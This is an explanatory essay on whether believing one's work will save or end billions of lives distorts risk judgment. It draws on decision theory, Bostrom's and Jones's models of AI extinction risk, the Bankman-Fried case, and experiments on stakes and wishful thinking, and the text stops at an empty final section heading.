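# Does believing you hold billions of lives in your hands distort risk judgment?

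## What would count as distorted risk judgment

Some people who build powerful technology believe their work will save a very large number of lives, or could end them. Physicists on weapons programmes and medical researchers have believed this, as do the heads of several AI companies today. Describing one's own work this way can be called salvation framing. Psychology, decision theory and history all bear on whether it makes people worse at judging danger, but the question has no settled answer.

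Suppose a researcher believes her project will save a billion people. A colleague warns her that it could also cause a catastrophe, and she has to decide whether it is safe to continue. If she continues, we can infer very little about her judgment from that alone, because her belief could have affected the decision in several ways, some of them reasonable.

### What the belief might change

The belief might change a person's risk estimate, which is the probability she gives to the catastrophe, or her risk threshold, which is the highest probability of catastrophe she will accept for the benefit on offer. It might also change how confident she is in either number and whether she lets others, such as a regulator or a rival laboratory, check them.

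Her estimate of the danger can be factually wrong. The threshold depends on what she values and stands to gain. Other people may find it selfish or reckless, but they can't prove it wrong by measuring the danger more carefully.

Medicine has long separated estimating a risk from deciding what to do about it. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, considered a doctor who is unsure whether a patient has a disease and who can withhold treatment, treat at once, or order a test first. The doctor estimates the probability of disease, but the cut-off points between the options depend on the reliability and dangers of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment. Two doctors who agree that a patient has a 30% chance of the disease may act differently because one of them has a gentler drug, and neither has misjudged anything. The 1983 "Red Book"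 gave American regulators similar advice. As the National Academies describe it, the book recommended a clear conceptual distinction between risk assessment, which deals with the scientific findings, and risk management, which brings in political, economic and social considerations.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of the limits that regulators set for accidents killing 1,000 people. The acceptable yearly probability ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and the country. A lenient limit is therefore weak evidence that the officials who set it fail to see danger.

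### A worked example

The standard way to compare a risky benefit with a risky harm is to calculate expected value by multiplying the size of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A project with a 50% chance of saving 1 billion people has an expected value of 500 million lives saved, although it would never save exactly 500 million.

Suppose that the researcher's project has that 50% chance of saving 1 billion people, and also a probability p of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected loss is 8 billion times p. The project breaks even when the expected loss equals the expected gain:

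p = 0.5 × 1/8 = 6.25%

If she cares only about expected lives, her risk threshold is 6.25%, because above that the project would, on average, lose more lives than it saves.

If the benefit doubles, so that success would save 2 billion people, the threshold rises to 12.5%. She would now accept a project with a 10% chance of killing everyone, which she would have rejected before. Her neighbours may be appalled, but she has judged the danger correctly and her reasoning is unbiased.

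If the benefit is the original 1 billion lives and the true danger is still 10%, the project would cost 800 million lives in expectation and save 500 million, so she should stop. But she badly wants it to work, and her hope lowers her estimate of the danger from 10% to 5%. By her figures the expected loss is only 400 million, so she goes ahead. This is a distortion of the estimate. To an outside observer it looks just like the case of the doubled benefit, since in both she proceeds with a project that has a one in ten chance of killing everyone.

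The 50% chance of success and the billion lives are also estimates, and a hopeful person can overestimate them as easily as they can underestimate the danger. If the true chance of success were 20%, the break-even point would be 2.5%. A high threshold can therefore still reflect distorted judgment, because the person who sets it may assess the danger accurately but exaggerate the benefit.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asked how large a one-off risk of human extinction a society should accept in exchange for AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. Under one common assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value, he found that it should accept a 4.9% risk. When he supposed that AI would also halve the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk rose to 29%. Extra wealth has diminishing returns, whereas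 extra years of life are, as he puts it, "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. A promise to save lives, as in salvation framing, can therefore greatly raise the risk someone is willing to accept without any error in their reasoning.

Small errors in the estimate can matter just as much. In a simpler model, Jones let the danger build up for as long as society runs the AI, and assumed that extra consumption loses its value more slowly. With a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the best policy was to run the AI for 40 years, accepting a cumulative one in three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With a 2% yearly risk, the best policy was to shut it down immediately. Jones made up both percentages for illustration, and he notes that the real range of uncertainty surely includes both. An error of one percentage point changes the decision only when the true risk is near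 the threshold. If the true yearly risk were 20%, hope would have to lower the estimate by much more to change the decision.

Attitudes to risk also differ between people. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones observes that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person and so be more willing to take such gambles. That would be a difference in threshold, and it may have existed before they believed in the mission.

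Neither calculation settles what anyone ought to do. The break-even example treats the death of all 8 billion people as eight times as bad as the death of 1 billion, and it leaves out future generations and the consent of those at risk. Jones concedes a similar point about his own models, which treat a 10% chance of extinction as being as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people feel that the 10% chance of extinction is worse, and anyone who does should accept less risk of extinction.

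### Confidence and outside checks

Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it rains on about ten of them. Overconfidence, or being surer than one's accuracy warrants, is common. Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* describes experiments in which people give a range that they are 90% sure contains a figure such as the length of the Nile. Such ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. Experts can be overconfident too. An analysis of 16,559 economic forecasts, reported in the Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), found that the forecasters had 53% confidence in their accuracy and were right 23% of the time. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, weather forecasters,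 expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers, who all get regular feedback, show little or no overconfidence. The economic forecasters also got regular feedback, so feedback is evidently not enough to prevent overconfidence, but a person judging a one-off catastrophe doesn't get any.

Overconfidence can do harm even when the estimate is right. Suppose the researcher puts the danger at 5% and is sure it lies between 4% and 6%. Every value she considers possible is below the break-even point of 6.25%, so further testing looks like a waste of time. If she admitted that the danger might be 1% or 20%, a test that could tell these apart might well be worth a delay, even if her best guess were still 5%. She would then be like Pauker and Kassirer's doctor who orders a test before treating.

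Outside checks can catch errors in a risk estimate and can reveal that the threshold for acceptable risk has been changed without notice. Koessler and colleagues point out that once a company has seen a risk estimate, it has a strong incentive to decide that the risk is acceptable. This is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so as to reach the conclusion one wants. Fixing the threshold in advance makes this harder, but it also gives the company more reason to produce a low estimate, and estimates for new technologies are uncertain and subjective enough to allow that. The remedies Koessler and colleagues discuss include using outside assessors and splitting a danger into steps, with a different person estimating each. For a biological attack, one assessor might judge the chance that the attackers acquire a pathogen, and another the chance that they manage to release it.

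Someone who thinks that delay will lead to deaths may sincerely resent being checked. If the project really will save a billion people, more people will die if it is held up for a year of review. Reluctance to submit to checks is therefore weaker evidence of distorted judgment than it first appears, though the risk of delay would be a hard reason to defend for refusing a quick and easy check.

An outsider often lacks the numbers to tell whether someone's estimate of a risk has changed or their threshold for accepting it has. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, mostly define unacceptable risk by what a model can do. Aviation and nuclear regulators, by contrast, state how probable and how severe a harm may be.

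### Reading the experiments

Psychologists usually report results as effect sizes. One common measure, d (or g), is the difference between two groups' averages in units of standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With a d of 0.2 and bell-shaped scores, about 58% of the higher-scoring group are above the other group's average, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. An effect of that size may be real but nearly useless for predicting what a particular laboratory director will do.

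Replication means testing an earlier claim again with independent evidence. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers, mostly with samples large enough to detect an effect of the original size almost every time. About half of the papers (49.3%) replicated by the usual test of statistical significance. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, roughly from a medium effect to a small one. Some decline was likely anyway, because the team selected only positive results to replicate.

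One striking result from one small experiment is weak evidence, whichever way it points, in large part because of publication bias: studies that find an effect are published more often than those that don't. Van Aert and van Assen (2017) note in *Examining reproducibility in psychology* that about 95% of published psychology results are statistically significant in the predicted direction. Yet they cite estimates that an average study in the field has only a 35% to 47% chance of detecting a true effect, so many studies without significant results must have gone unpublished. Kühberger, Fritz and Scherndl (2014), in *Publication Bias in Psychology*, sampled 1,000 articles and found that smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a pattern that would arise if small studies were published mainly when they found large effects. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect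 Sizes in Psychological Research*, describe a project in which the median effect across 28 studies shrank from d = 0.60 to d = 0.15 on replication.

### Rival hypotheses

A person who longs to save a billion lives may look for reasons to think the project is safe, or may feel that ordinary precautions do not apply. Many people guess that vast stakes make people careless in these ways, but the general evidence for wishful thinking is weaker than its reputation. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviewed the research and found limited evidence that desire makes people more optimistic. It also discussed how desire might make them less optimistic. Many of the earlier experiments concerned pleasant outcomes such as winning a lottery, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Making the future too bright* (2024). Joël van der Weele, Jan Engelmann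 and their colleagues there also tested unpleasant outcomes, which seem a closer match for catastrophe.

Vast stakes could at least as plausibly make people more careful, just as most people inspect a parachute more closely than an umbrella. Someone who thinks that 8 billion lives depend on her may search harder for flaws, invite criticism, and insist on a risk threshold well below the break-even point. But fear may also distort her judgment by making her too cautious. If the true danger in the example were 3% and fear raised her estimate to 10%, she would abandon a project that would have saved a net 260 million lives in expectation.

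Stakes might also make no difference. The researcher would then be as overconfident about the end of the world as other people are about factual questions such as the length of the Nile. Salvation framing would not be the cause, though an ordinary error would have far worse consequences.

The belief might also affect a person's estimate of a risk differently from her threshold for accepting it. She could put the danger at a sober 10%, worry about it in public, and proceed anyway because she expects enormous benefits. Someone who saw only her estimate would call her careful, even if her conduct looked reckless.

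Different kinds of evidence bear on these possibilities. Formal arguments can show what a consistent person should do when the stakes are vast, and where such reasoning goes wrong, but not how people behave. Experiments can isolate a cause because researchers can randomly assign participants to high or low stakes, or to a noble or neutral purpose. Studies of grandiosity and power can show that certain people take more risks, but they often leave open whether a grand mission made those people bold or they were already bold and sought one out. Case histories cover real decisions with many lives at stake, but they have no comparison group, and historians have more reason to write about disasters and triumphs than about quietly cancelled projects. Company statements sometimes include an actual probability, but the people who give it know that investors and regulators are listening.

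No experiment can give anyone real power over billions of lives. Participants decide about modest payments, other people's money or imaginary epidemics, which is very different from being able to kill everyone. An effect that grows with the stakes might be too small to detect when only ten dollars is at stake, and people who are careless on a questionnaire might be careful if the deaths were real.

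## Theory on what vast stakes justify and where the reasoning fails

Someone who expects a project to save billions of lives can rationally accept more danger than someone who expects modest benefits, as the break-even example showed. How much more depends on whose lives count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that the number of people who could live in the future is a reason for extreme caution, and in 2026 that people alive today might gain from accepting a high risk of extinction.

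### Future people and present people

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that it has 10¹³ stars, that each could power computers running 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷ operations a second. On those figures, each century of delay loses about 10³⁸ potential lives, or 10²⁹ a second. Counting only biological humans, at 10 billion per star, he still put the loss at more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

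Bostrom concluded that safety should come far ahead of speed, even though this looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing we do now is likely to change when we settle them by more than years or decades. If the usable future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of it. One extra percentage point of existential risk, meaning the risk of a disaster that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, loses the same share on average. Bostrom therefore reckoned that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. His conclusion applies to a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible, whenever people live them.

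Some people hold what philosophers call a person-affecting view, which says we owe our concern mainly to people who already exist or will exist anyway, rather than to people who may never exist. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone with this view would have to balance the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the benefits arrive.

He returned to that case in a working paper. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he supposes that superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. His simplest model gives the average living person 40 more years without it. With it, everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which works out at about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance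 that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

If superintelligence would prevent all of the 170,000 deaths that occur each day, delaying it by a year would lose 62 million lives, or just under 0.8% of the world's population. Counting only the lives of existing people, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of about 15 months. *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which also counted future lives, put the figure at 10 million years.

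Most real decisions are about when to launch, since safety research may lower the risk in the meantime. Bostrom's model gives the best waiting time as

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now.

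Suppose launching superintelligence carries a 20% risk and safety work removes a tenth of that risk each year. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by two percentage points. But the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so about 2% of people die because of the wait. The gain and loss nearly cancel, and the paper's tables put the best delay at 8.1 months. The best delay is 9.4 years for a 50% risk and zero for a 5% risk.

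Bostrom gets a yearly death rate of 2.5% by spreading deaths evenly over a 40-year life expectancy, but most people die late in life, and his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies a rate of under 0.8%. If safety improves by a tenth each year, a 2.5% death rate favours launching at once whenever the risk of killing everyone is below about 19%. With the actual death rate, that limit drops to about 6%. A 10% risk would therefore justify launching immediately under Bostrom's rate, but waiting under the actual one.

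The best time to launch depends as much on values as on facts. If the risk is 50% and safety work removes only 1% of it each year, the best choice is to launch immediately. If people also value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best choice is to wait 29 years. Bostrom also observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, so he tries a version of the model in which extra years lose some of their value. This change makes the results somewhat more cautious.

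He advises moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers can test the actual system. He adds that testing helps only if those in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results. He also warns that the paper leaves out future generations and does not support any particular policy by itself.

So vast stakes can justify a high risk threshold without any bias, but only if the benefit goes largely to people alive now or the project reduces other existential risks by more than it adds. AI companies often make an argument of the second kind when they claim that a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. Anyone who argues for hurrying because the whole future of humanity is at stake needs to explain why Bostrom's 2003 argument doesn't apply.

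### When any one group can act alone

A sincere person who has settled these questions can still go wrong, even without wishful thinking. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several groups that each want only the common good and can launch a project without the others' agreement.

Suppose the project's true value is −1, meaning it would do more harm than good. Five groups assess it independently. Their errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so no group is biased towards optimism or pessimism. Each group goes ahead if its estimate is positive, which requires overestimating the value by more than 1. Each group has a 16% chance of doing this. The chance that all five hold back is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so there is a 58% chance that at least one group launches the harmful project.

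A group that goes ahead will have overestimated the project by about 1.5 on average. An observer who studied only that group might conclude that its sense of mission had clouded its judgment, when it had overestimated the most by chance. This makes it hard to diagnose bias in the founders of dangerous projects, because most people who thought such a project was a bad idea never started one.

Larger stakes alone do not make the curse more likely. If both the harm and the errors are a billion times bigger, the chance that at least one of the five groups goes ahead is still 58%. But estimates of a new technology's effects on all of humanity are probably less reliable than estimates for an ordinary project. If the errors were twice as large relative to the harm, that chance would rise to 84%.

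A majority vote among the five groups would cut the chance of launching from 58% to about 3%. If the groups can't communicate, each can require a margin of safety before going ahead. In a version of the model where good and bad projects are equally common, Bostrom and colleagues found that each of four groups should go ahead only if its estimate of the project's value is above 1. A project with a true value of −1 would then get through about 9% of the time, compared with 50% if all four acted on any positive estimate.

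The curse also works in reverse. If any one of five groups can block a project, one of them will often block a good project because it underestimates the project's value. A rule that gives every cautious party a veto therefore also leads to deaths.

A harder objection, which Bostrom and colleagues concede, is that much of what we now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them. One example they give is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay replying to the paper, builds on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies were often so hostile to independent action that a push towards it did some good.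 Neither side has a representative sample of unilateral acts. The mathematics shows that the curse exists whenever errors are at least partly independent, but not whether a given field has too much unilateral action or too little.

### Choosing the option that looks best

People who want to do as much good as possible often compare many projects and choose the most promising. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that people who choose this way should expect to be disappointed, even if all their estimates are unbiased, because the option with the highest estimate is likely to be one whose value they overestimated.

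The forum page *Optimizer's curse* quotes Smith and Winkler's simplest example, in which three options are all worth zero and the estimates of their value have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average 0.85, so the person who chooses that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With ten such options, the average disappointment is about 1.5. The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in value, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed when they corrected some of the paper's simulation results.

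Their remedy is to adjust each estimate towards what is typical for projects of its kind, and to adjust it more when it is less reliable. Suppose the true values of such projects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors in the estimates also have a standard deviation of 1, the best guess is half the original estimate. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, the best guess is a tenth of the original estimate. An estimate based on little evidence that a project will save a billion lives should therefore shrink a great deal.

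An overestimated benefit also raises the risk threshold. If the researcher in the break-even example had picked her project from a long list, and the best guess of its benefit was half her estimate, her threshold should have been about 3.1%, not 6.25%. The curse can affect her estimate of the danger too. If she compares several designs and picks the one that looks safest, she has probably underestimated its risk.

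The project with the highest estimate may still be the best available, and if all the estimates are equally reliable, the correction doesn't change how the projects rank. But the corrected estimate may be too low to justify the project's danger.

### Double or nothing with the world

A risk-neutral person judges a bet only by its expected value, however widely the possible outcomes are spread. A bet might have a 51% chance of doubling everything of value and a 49% chance of destroying it all. Each round multiplies the expected value by 2 × 0.51, or 1.02, so a risk-neutral person should play, and play again after every win.

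After ten rounds, the expected value has risen by 22%, but the chance of still having anything is 0.51 to the power of ten, or 0.12%. All of the expected value comes from that roughly 1-in-840 chance of ending up with 1,024 worlds instead of one. Someone who never stops playing is certain to lose everything eventually, even though each bet looks like an improvement.

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen put this bet to Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and had promised to give away most of his fortune. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), Cowen first asked whether a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Bankman-Fried replied, "Yes, that I feel very strongly about." He wanted to be sure that the second Earth would add value, since humanity might have settled it anyway, and asked how anyone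 would know that the offer was genuine, but he accepted the bet as a pure hypothetical. Cowen objected that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, as in the St. Petersburg paradox, a puzzle about a gamble with infinite expected value. Bankman-Fried said it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

The arithmetic in that answer is correct. For any fixed number of rounds, a person who truly values two worlds exactly twice as much as one does best by playing. Most people would find this threshold for risk monstrous, but Bankman-Fried had not misjudged the odds. In practice, nobody knows that the odds are 51%. If they were really 49%, ten rounds would lower the expected value by 18%, and people who look for favourable bets tend to pick ones whose odds they have overestimated, a problem known as the optimiser's curse. An ordinary gambler can allow for such errors by staking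 only part of their money each time, which is impossible when the stake is the whole world.

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later. Caroline Ellison, who had run his trading firm Alameda Research, testified for the prosecution. According to The Block's *Inside the trial*, she said that he called himself "truly risk neutral" and would flip a coin that might destroy the world if a win would make the world more than twice as good. Michigan Public (2023) reported her testimony that in 2021 he wanted Alameda to put $3 billion into speculative investments and that she had to model the effect on its balance sheet. Weiss (2023), in *Caroline Ellison's latest testimony included utilitarianism, Saudi money, Thai prostitutes*, reported that she also described him as a utilitarian who thought rules against lying and stealing did not fit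 his framework.

At Sam Bankman-Fried's sentencing in March 2024, his lawyer argued that he had acted with "math in his head" and not out of malice. The prosecutor replied that, in that case, Bankman-Fried would do it again if he thought the math justified it (Axios, *It haunts me every day*, 2024). The judge took a similar view and sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Customers had lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion (Neumeister, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, 2026).

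The trial is good evidence that Bankman-Fried's tolerance for risk extended beyond thought experiments, but much weaker evidence that a belief in saving the world caused his crimes. Ellison had pleaded guilty and had reason to help the prosecution. The appeals court found that Bankman-Fried had spent customers' money on real estate and political contributions as well as investments, which fits ordinary self-interest at least as well as utilitarian calculation. He may also have loved gambling before he adopted a philosophy that suited it.

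Bankman-Fried's success before the collapse proves little about his judgment either. When many people take huge risks, a few will win big and become famous. He made a similar point on the Dwarkesh Podcast, saying that people trying to help the world would be overrepresented among the most successful "and maybe least successful".

### Distrusting a good reason to break a rule

The two curses affect even people whose estimates contain only random error, and the double-or-nothing bettor can judge the odds correctly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, described an error that does require a psychological bias. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), he argued that people evolved to believe sincerely that they seek power for the good of the group, while their behaviour tends to benefit themselves. He compared this to running on "corrupted hardware". If he is right,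 the feeling that the world would be better off with you in charge is weak evidence that it would be, because you would probably feel that way either way.

Feeling convinced that breaking a serious moral rule is for the best could be weak evidence that it is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that breaking the rule really is for the best in one case out of 100. People recognise such a case 90% of the time, but they are also wrongly convinced in 10% of the other cases. Out of 1,000 cases, they will be rightly convinced in 9 and wrongly convinced in 99, so someone who feels convinced has about an 8% chance of being right.

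Yudkowsky's answer is to follow the rule even when breaking it would help. He thinks it may be wiser not to weaken this to "when it seems like it would help", because people with the bias will reply that in their case it really would. Fourteen years before FTX collapsed, he listed stealing from banks to fund altruistic projects among the things he does not do.

A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, might object that this prohibition sacrifices lives whenever the exception is genuine. Yudkowsky, also a consequentialist, accepts that. He defends the prohibition by its results, arguing that people who allow themselves exceptions do more harm than people who don't. Bostrom and colleagues describe a related position, rule consequentialism, which holds that the right rules are those whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. On either view, the prohibition could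 be wrong for a being without the bias, and Yudkowsky acknowledges this for a well-designed AI.

Vast stakes weaken this defence. Suppose that breaking the rule will kill a million people and might save a billion. Even an 8% chance of being right is worth about 80 million lives in expectation, so the calculation favours breaking the rule even after accounting for the bias. The consequentialist can reply that real opportunities to save a billion people by breaking a rule are far rarer than one in 100. If they are one in a million, and people are still wrongly convinced 10% of the time, the chance of being right falls to about nine in a million. Breaking the rule would then save only 9,000 lives in expectation, far fewer than the million it would take.

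That reply depends on how rare the genuine cases are and how often people wrongly believe they are in one, and nobody has measured either. Yudkowsky supports his claim about human nature with an evolutionary story and an appeal to history, but reports no experiments. If grand aims make people more likely to wrongly believe they are in such a case, those who hold them have more reason than most to keep to the rules. If grand aims make people check their reasoning more carefully, the case for an absolute prohibition is weaker, although both curses would remain.

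## Experiments on whether higher stakes make people overconfident

Several researchers have tested whether people reason more carefully when more depends on the answer. They raised the stakes of an ordinary judgment and measured the effect on people's confidence and accuracy.

### An exam that counted

The most direct test is an experiment that the psychologist Joan Sieber reported in 1974. Forty students took a multiple-choice test with four possible answers to each question, and divided 100% among the answers according to how likely they thought each was to be correct. Half believed the test was their last chance at the midterm exam, while the others believed their score would not affect their grade.

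Sieber marked the test with a proper scoring rule, which gives people the best average score when they state their true beliefs. Under one common rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and 1 if the answer is correct, or 0 if it is wrong. A student with a 70% chance of being right would average a penalty of 0.21 if she says 70%, and 0.30 if she says 100%. The students whose grades depended on the test therefore had the most to gain from admitting doubt.

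*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reports that students whose score counted claimed complete certainty on 90% of the questions, compared with 77% for students whose score did not count. The students with more at stake also appeared less well calibrated.

Sieber's result is what we would expect if high stakes cause overconfidence, but the evidence is thin. The test seems to have been easy, since the students with nothing at stake were right 98.7% of the time when they claimed to be certain. Each half of the class gave 400 answers, and the students with more at stake expressed any doubt in only about 40 of theirs. Lichtenstein and colleagues thought this was too little data for a firm conclusion. They had simulated a person who says 80% when she should say 70%, and 20% when she should say 35%. Sieber's students answered only 20 questions each, and even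 on a test of 100, this simulated person could have up to a 50% chance of looking perfectly calibrated.

The students may also have been gambling. Reporting honest probabilities gives the best score on average, but a student who needs an unusually high mark may do better by claiming certainty and hoping to be right. She would then be reporting more confidence than she felt because she was willing to take more risk, while her judgment of what she knew stayed the same.

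Nobody seems to have published a direct replication.

### A month's income for the right answer

Economists have often suspected that people make mistakes in experiments because they have no reason to try harder. To test this, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,236 students for *Cognitive Biases* in Nairobi, where a research budget could pay for very large prizes. For a correct answer, some students could earn a bonus of 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) and others 13,000 shillings, slightly more than the median student's monthly income.

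The students worked on problems that people reliably get wrong. In one, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of women without cancer. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer? Among 1,000 women, about 8 of the 10 with cancer will test positive, and so will about 95 of the 990 without it. The answer is 8 out of 103, or about 8%. Most people guess far higher because they neglect how rare the disease is.

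The large bonus made students spend about 40% longer on each question but barely improved their answers. When the problem about screening (or a similar one about car accidents) used percentages, about 11% of students answered correctly for the small bonus and 8% for the large one, a difference that could easily be chance. Students offered the large bonus still based estimates on an irrelevant number they had just seen, and they did not do significantly better on a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule.

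The exception was a pair of trick questions, on which the share of correct answers rose from 38% to about 48%. One of them says that a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and that the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5. Students can catch this mistake by checking the obvious answer, since a 10-shilling ball would mean a 110-shilling bat and a total of 120, but thinking longer does little for students who don't know how to combine a base rate with a test result. Across all the tasks, an extra minute of thought was associated with only about a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of being right.

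At the end, Enke and colleagues asked the students to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 7. The average was 6.2 for both the trick questions and the card puzzle, although the students got well over half of these wrong. The size of the bonus barely changed these ratings. The scale doesn't measure probabilities, so it can't show exactly how overconfident the students were. They also earned nothing for rating themselves honestly. Still, if high stakes inflated confidence as strongly as Sieber's result suggests, a sample thirty times as large as Sieber's should have shown some sign of it.

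Enke and colleagues also asked 68 researchers and students of experimental economics to predict the results. On average, they expected the large bonus to improve performance by about 25% over the small one, which was more than it did. People who assume that a laboratory director will reason clearly because so much depends on it may be making the same mistake.

### When the truth is frightening

A cash prize gives people a reason to find the right answer. The prospect of a catastrophe does too, but it also gives them a reason to avoid that answer, since believing in the danger is unpleasant. The Amsterdam experiments on unpleasant outcomes tested whether people threatened with harm misread evidence as more reassuring than it is.

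In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) first tested 60 people, using electric shocks that each person had rated between 7 and 9 on a ten-point pain scale. A striped patch flashed on a screen for 150 milliseconds, and participants had to say whether it tilted left or right. They knew beforehand which tilt carried a one in three chance of a shock within the next few seconds, whatever they answered. Wrongly believing that they had seen the safe tilt might make the wait more bearable.

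Participants identified the safe tilt correctly 72.3% of the time and the dangerous one 68.6% of the time. Three further experiments, with 1,054 people online, replaced the shock with a loss of money, and the gaps in accuracy were about 17, 4 and 8 percentage points. Across all participants in the four experiments, accuracy averaged 78.1% when the correct answer was harmless and 69.8% when it was threatening.

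The results don't fit well with the idea that fear simply made people careless. When Engelmann and colleagues removed the threat, accuracy was between the two figures, as expected if people lean towards the comforting answer and are sometimes right by luck. Most participants understood that their answers had no effect on the losses, and they showed about as much wishful thinking as those who did not.

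The bias was small when people stated probabilities. In the shock experiment, the dangerous tilt appeared half the time, and participants put the probability that they had seen it at 48.6% on average. An error of that size would rarely change a decision. But the bias grew as the evidence became harder to read. In the shock experiment, the accuracy gap was about 8 points for the most ambiguous patches and about 2.5 for the easier ones. Evidence about an unprecedented catastrophe is more ambiguous than the tilt of a striped patch, so the bias could be larger there, though nobody has measured it.

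Paying for accuracy usually didn't help. When the prize for a correct answer rose from 5 pence to £10 in one experiment, participants took longer and reported concentrating harder, but they were no less biased. In the fourth experiment, people had up to 40 seconds to judge whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, which was enough time to count them. Here the larger prize did reduce wishful thinking among those who said they sometimes counted. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little wishful thinking. But participants chose whether to count, so those who did may have been less prone to the bias anyway. Even so, it makes sense that money should help only when it leads people to gather better evidence.

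Other studies that Engelmann and colleagues review have found mixed evidence on whether real consequences make people more realistic. Simmons and Massey offered football fans up to $50 for accurate predictions, but the fans were still too optimistic about their own team. Armor and Sackett, however, found that people were more optimistic about hypothetical events than about real ones, which suggests that expecting a real result can make people less optimistic.

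Engelmann and colleagues found that the threat of a loss produced wishful thinking, but making the possible loss fifty times larger, from 10 pence to £5, had no clear further effect. The larger loss made people more anxious, raising their average anxiety rating from 3.4 to 4.2 on a five-point scale. However, it widened the accuracy gap by only 2.7 points, which was too little to distinguish from chance.

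In a fifth experiment, with 600 people, participants leaned towards optimism when they stood to lose money, but slightly towards pessimism when they stood to gain it. Half started with £16 and lost 50 pence whenever one of the patterns appeared (a loss frame). The other half started with nothing and gained 50 pence whenever the favourable pattern appeared (a gain frame). The expected earnings were £8 either way. People in the loss frame were about 14 points more accurate when the truth was good news than when it was bad news, while people in the gain frame were about 5 points more accurate when it was bad news. Some people in the gain frame may have been hedging, since a correct guess that they had won nothing could still earn them an accuracy bonus.

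These results complicate the idea that wanting to save the world makes people underestimate the danger of their work. If they carry over, dread of the catastrophe would lower someone's estimate of the risk more than hope for the benefits would. A person who rarely thinks about the danger might avoid this bias but would still be poorly placed to judge the danger.

Most people leaned towards the comforting answer, but some leaned the other way throughout an experiment. Those who said they tend to expect the worst showed somewhat less wishful thinking, although the link was weak. We therefore can't predict from an average effect of a few points how a particular founder or scientist will respond to fear.

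### Margins of safety and the effects of stress

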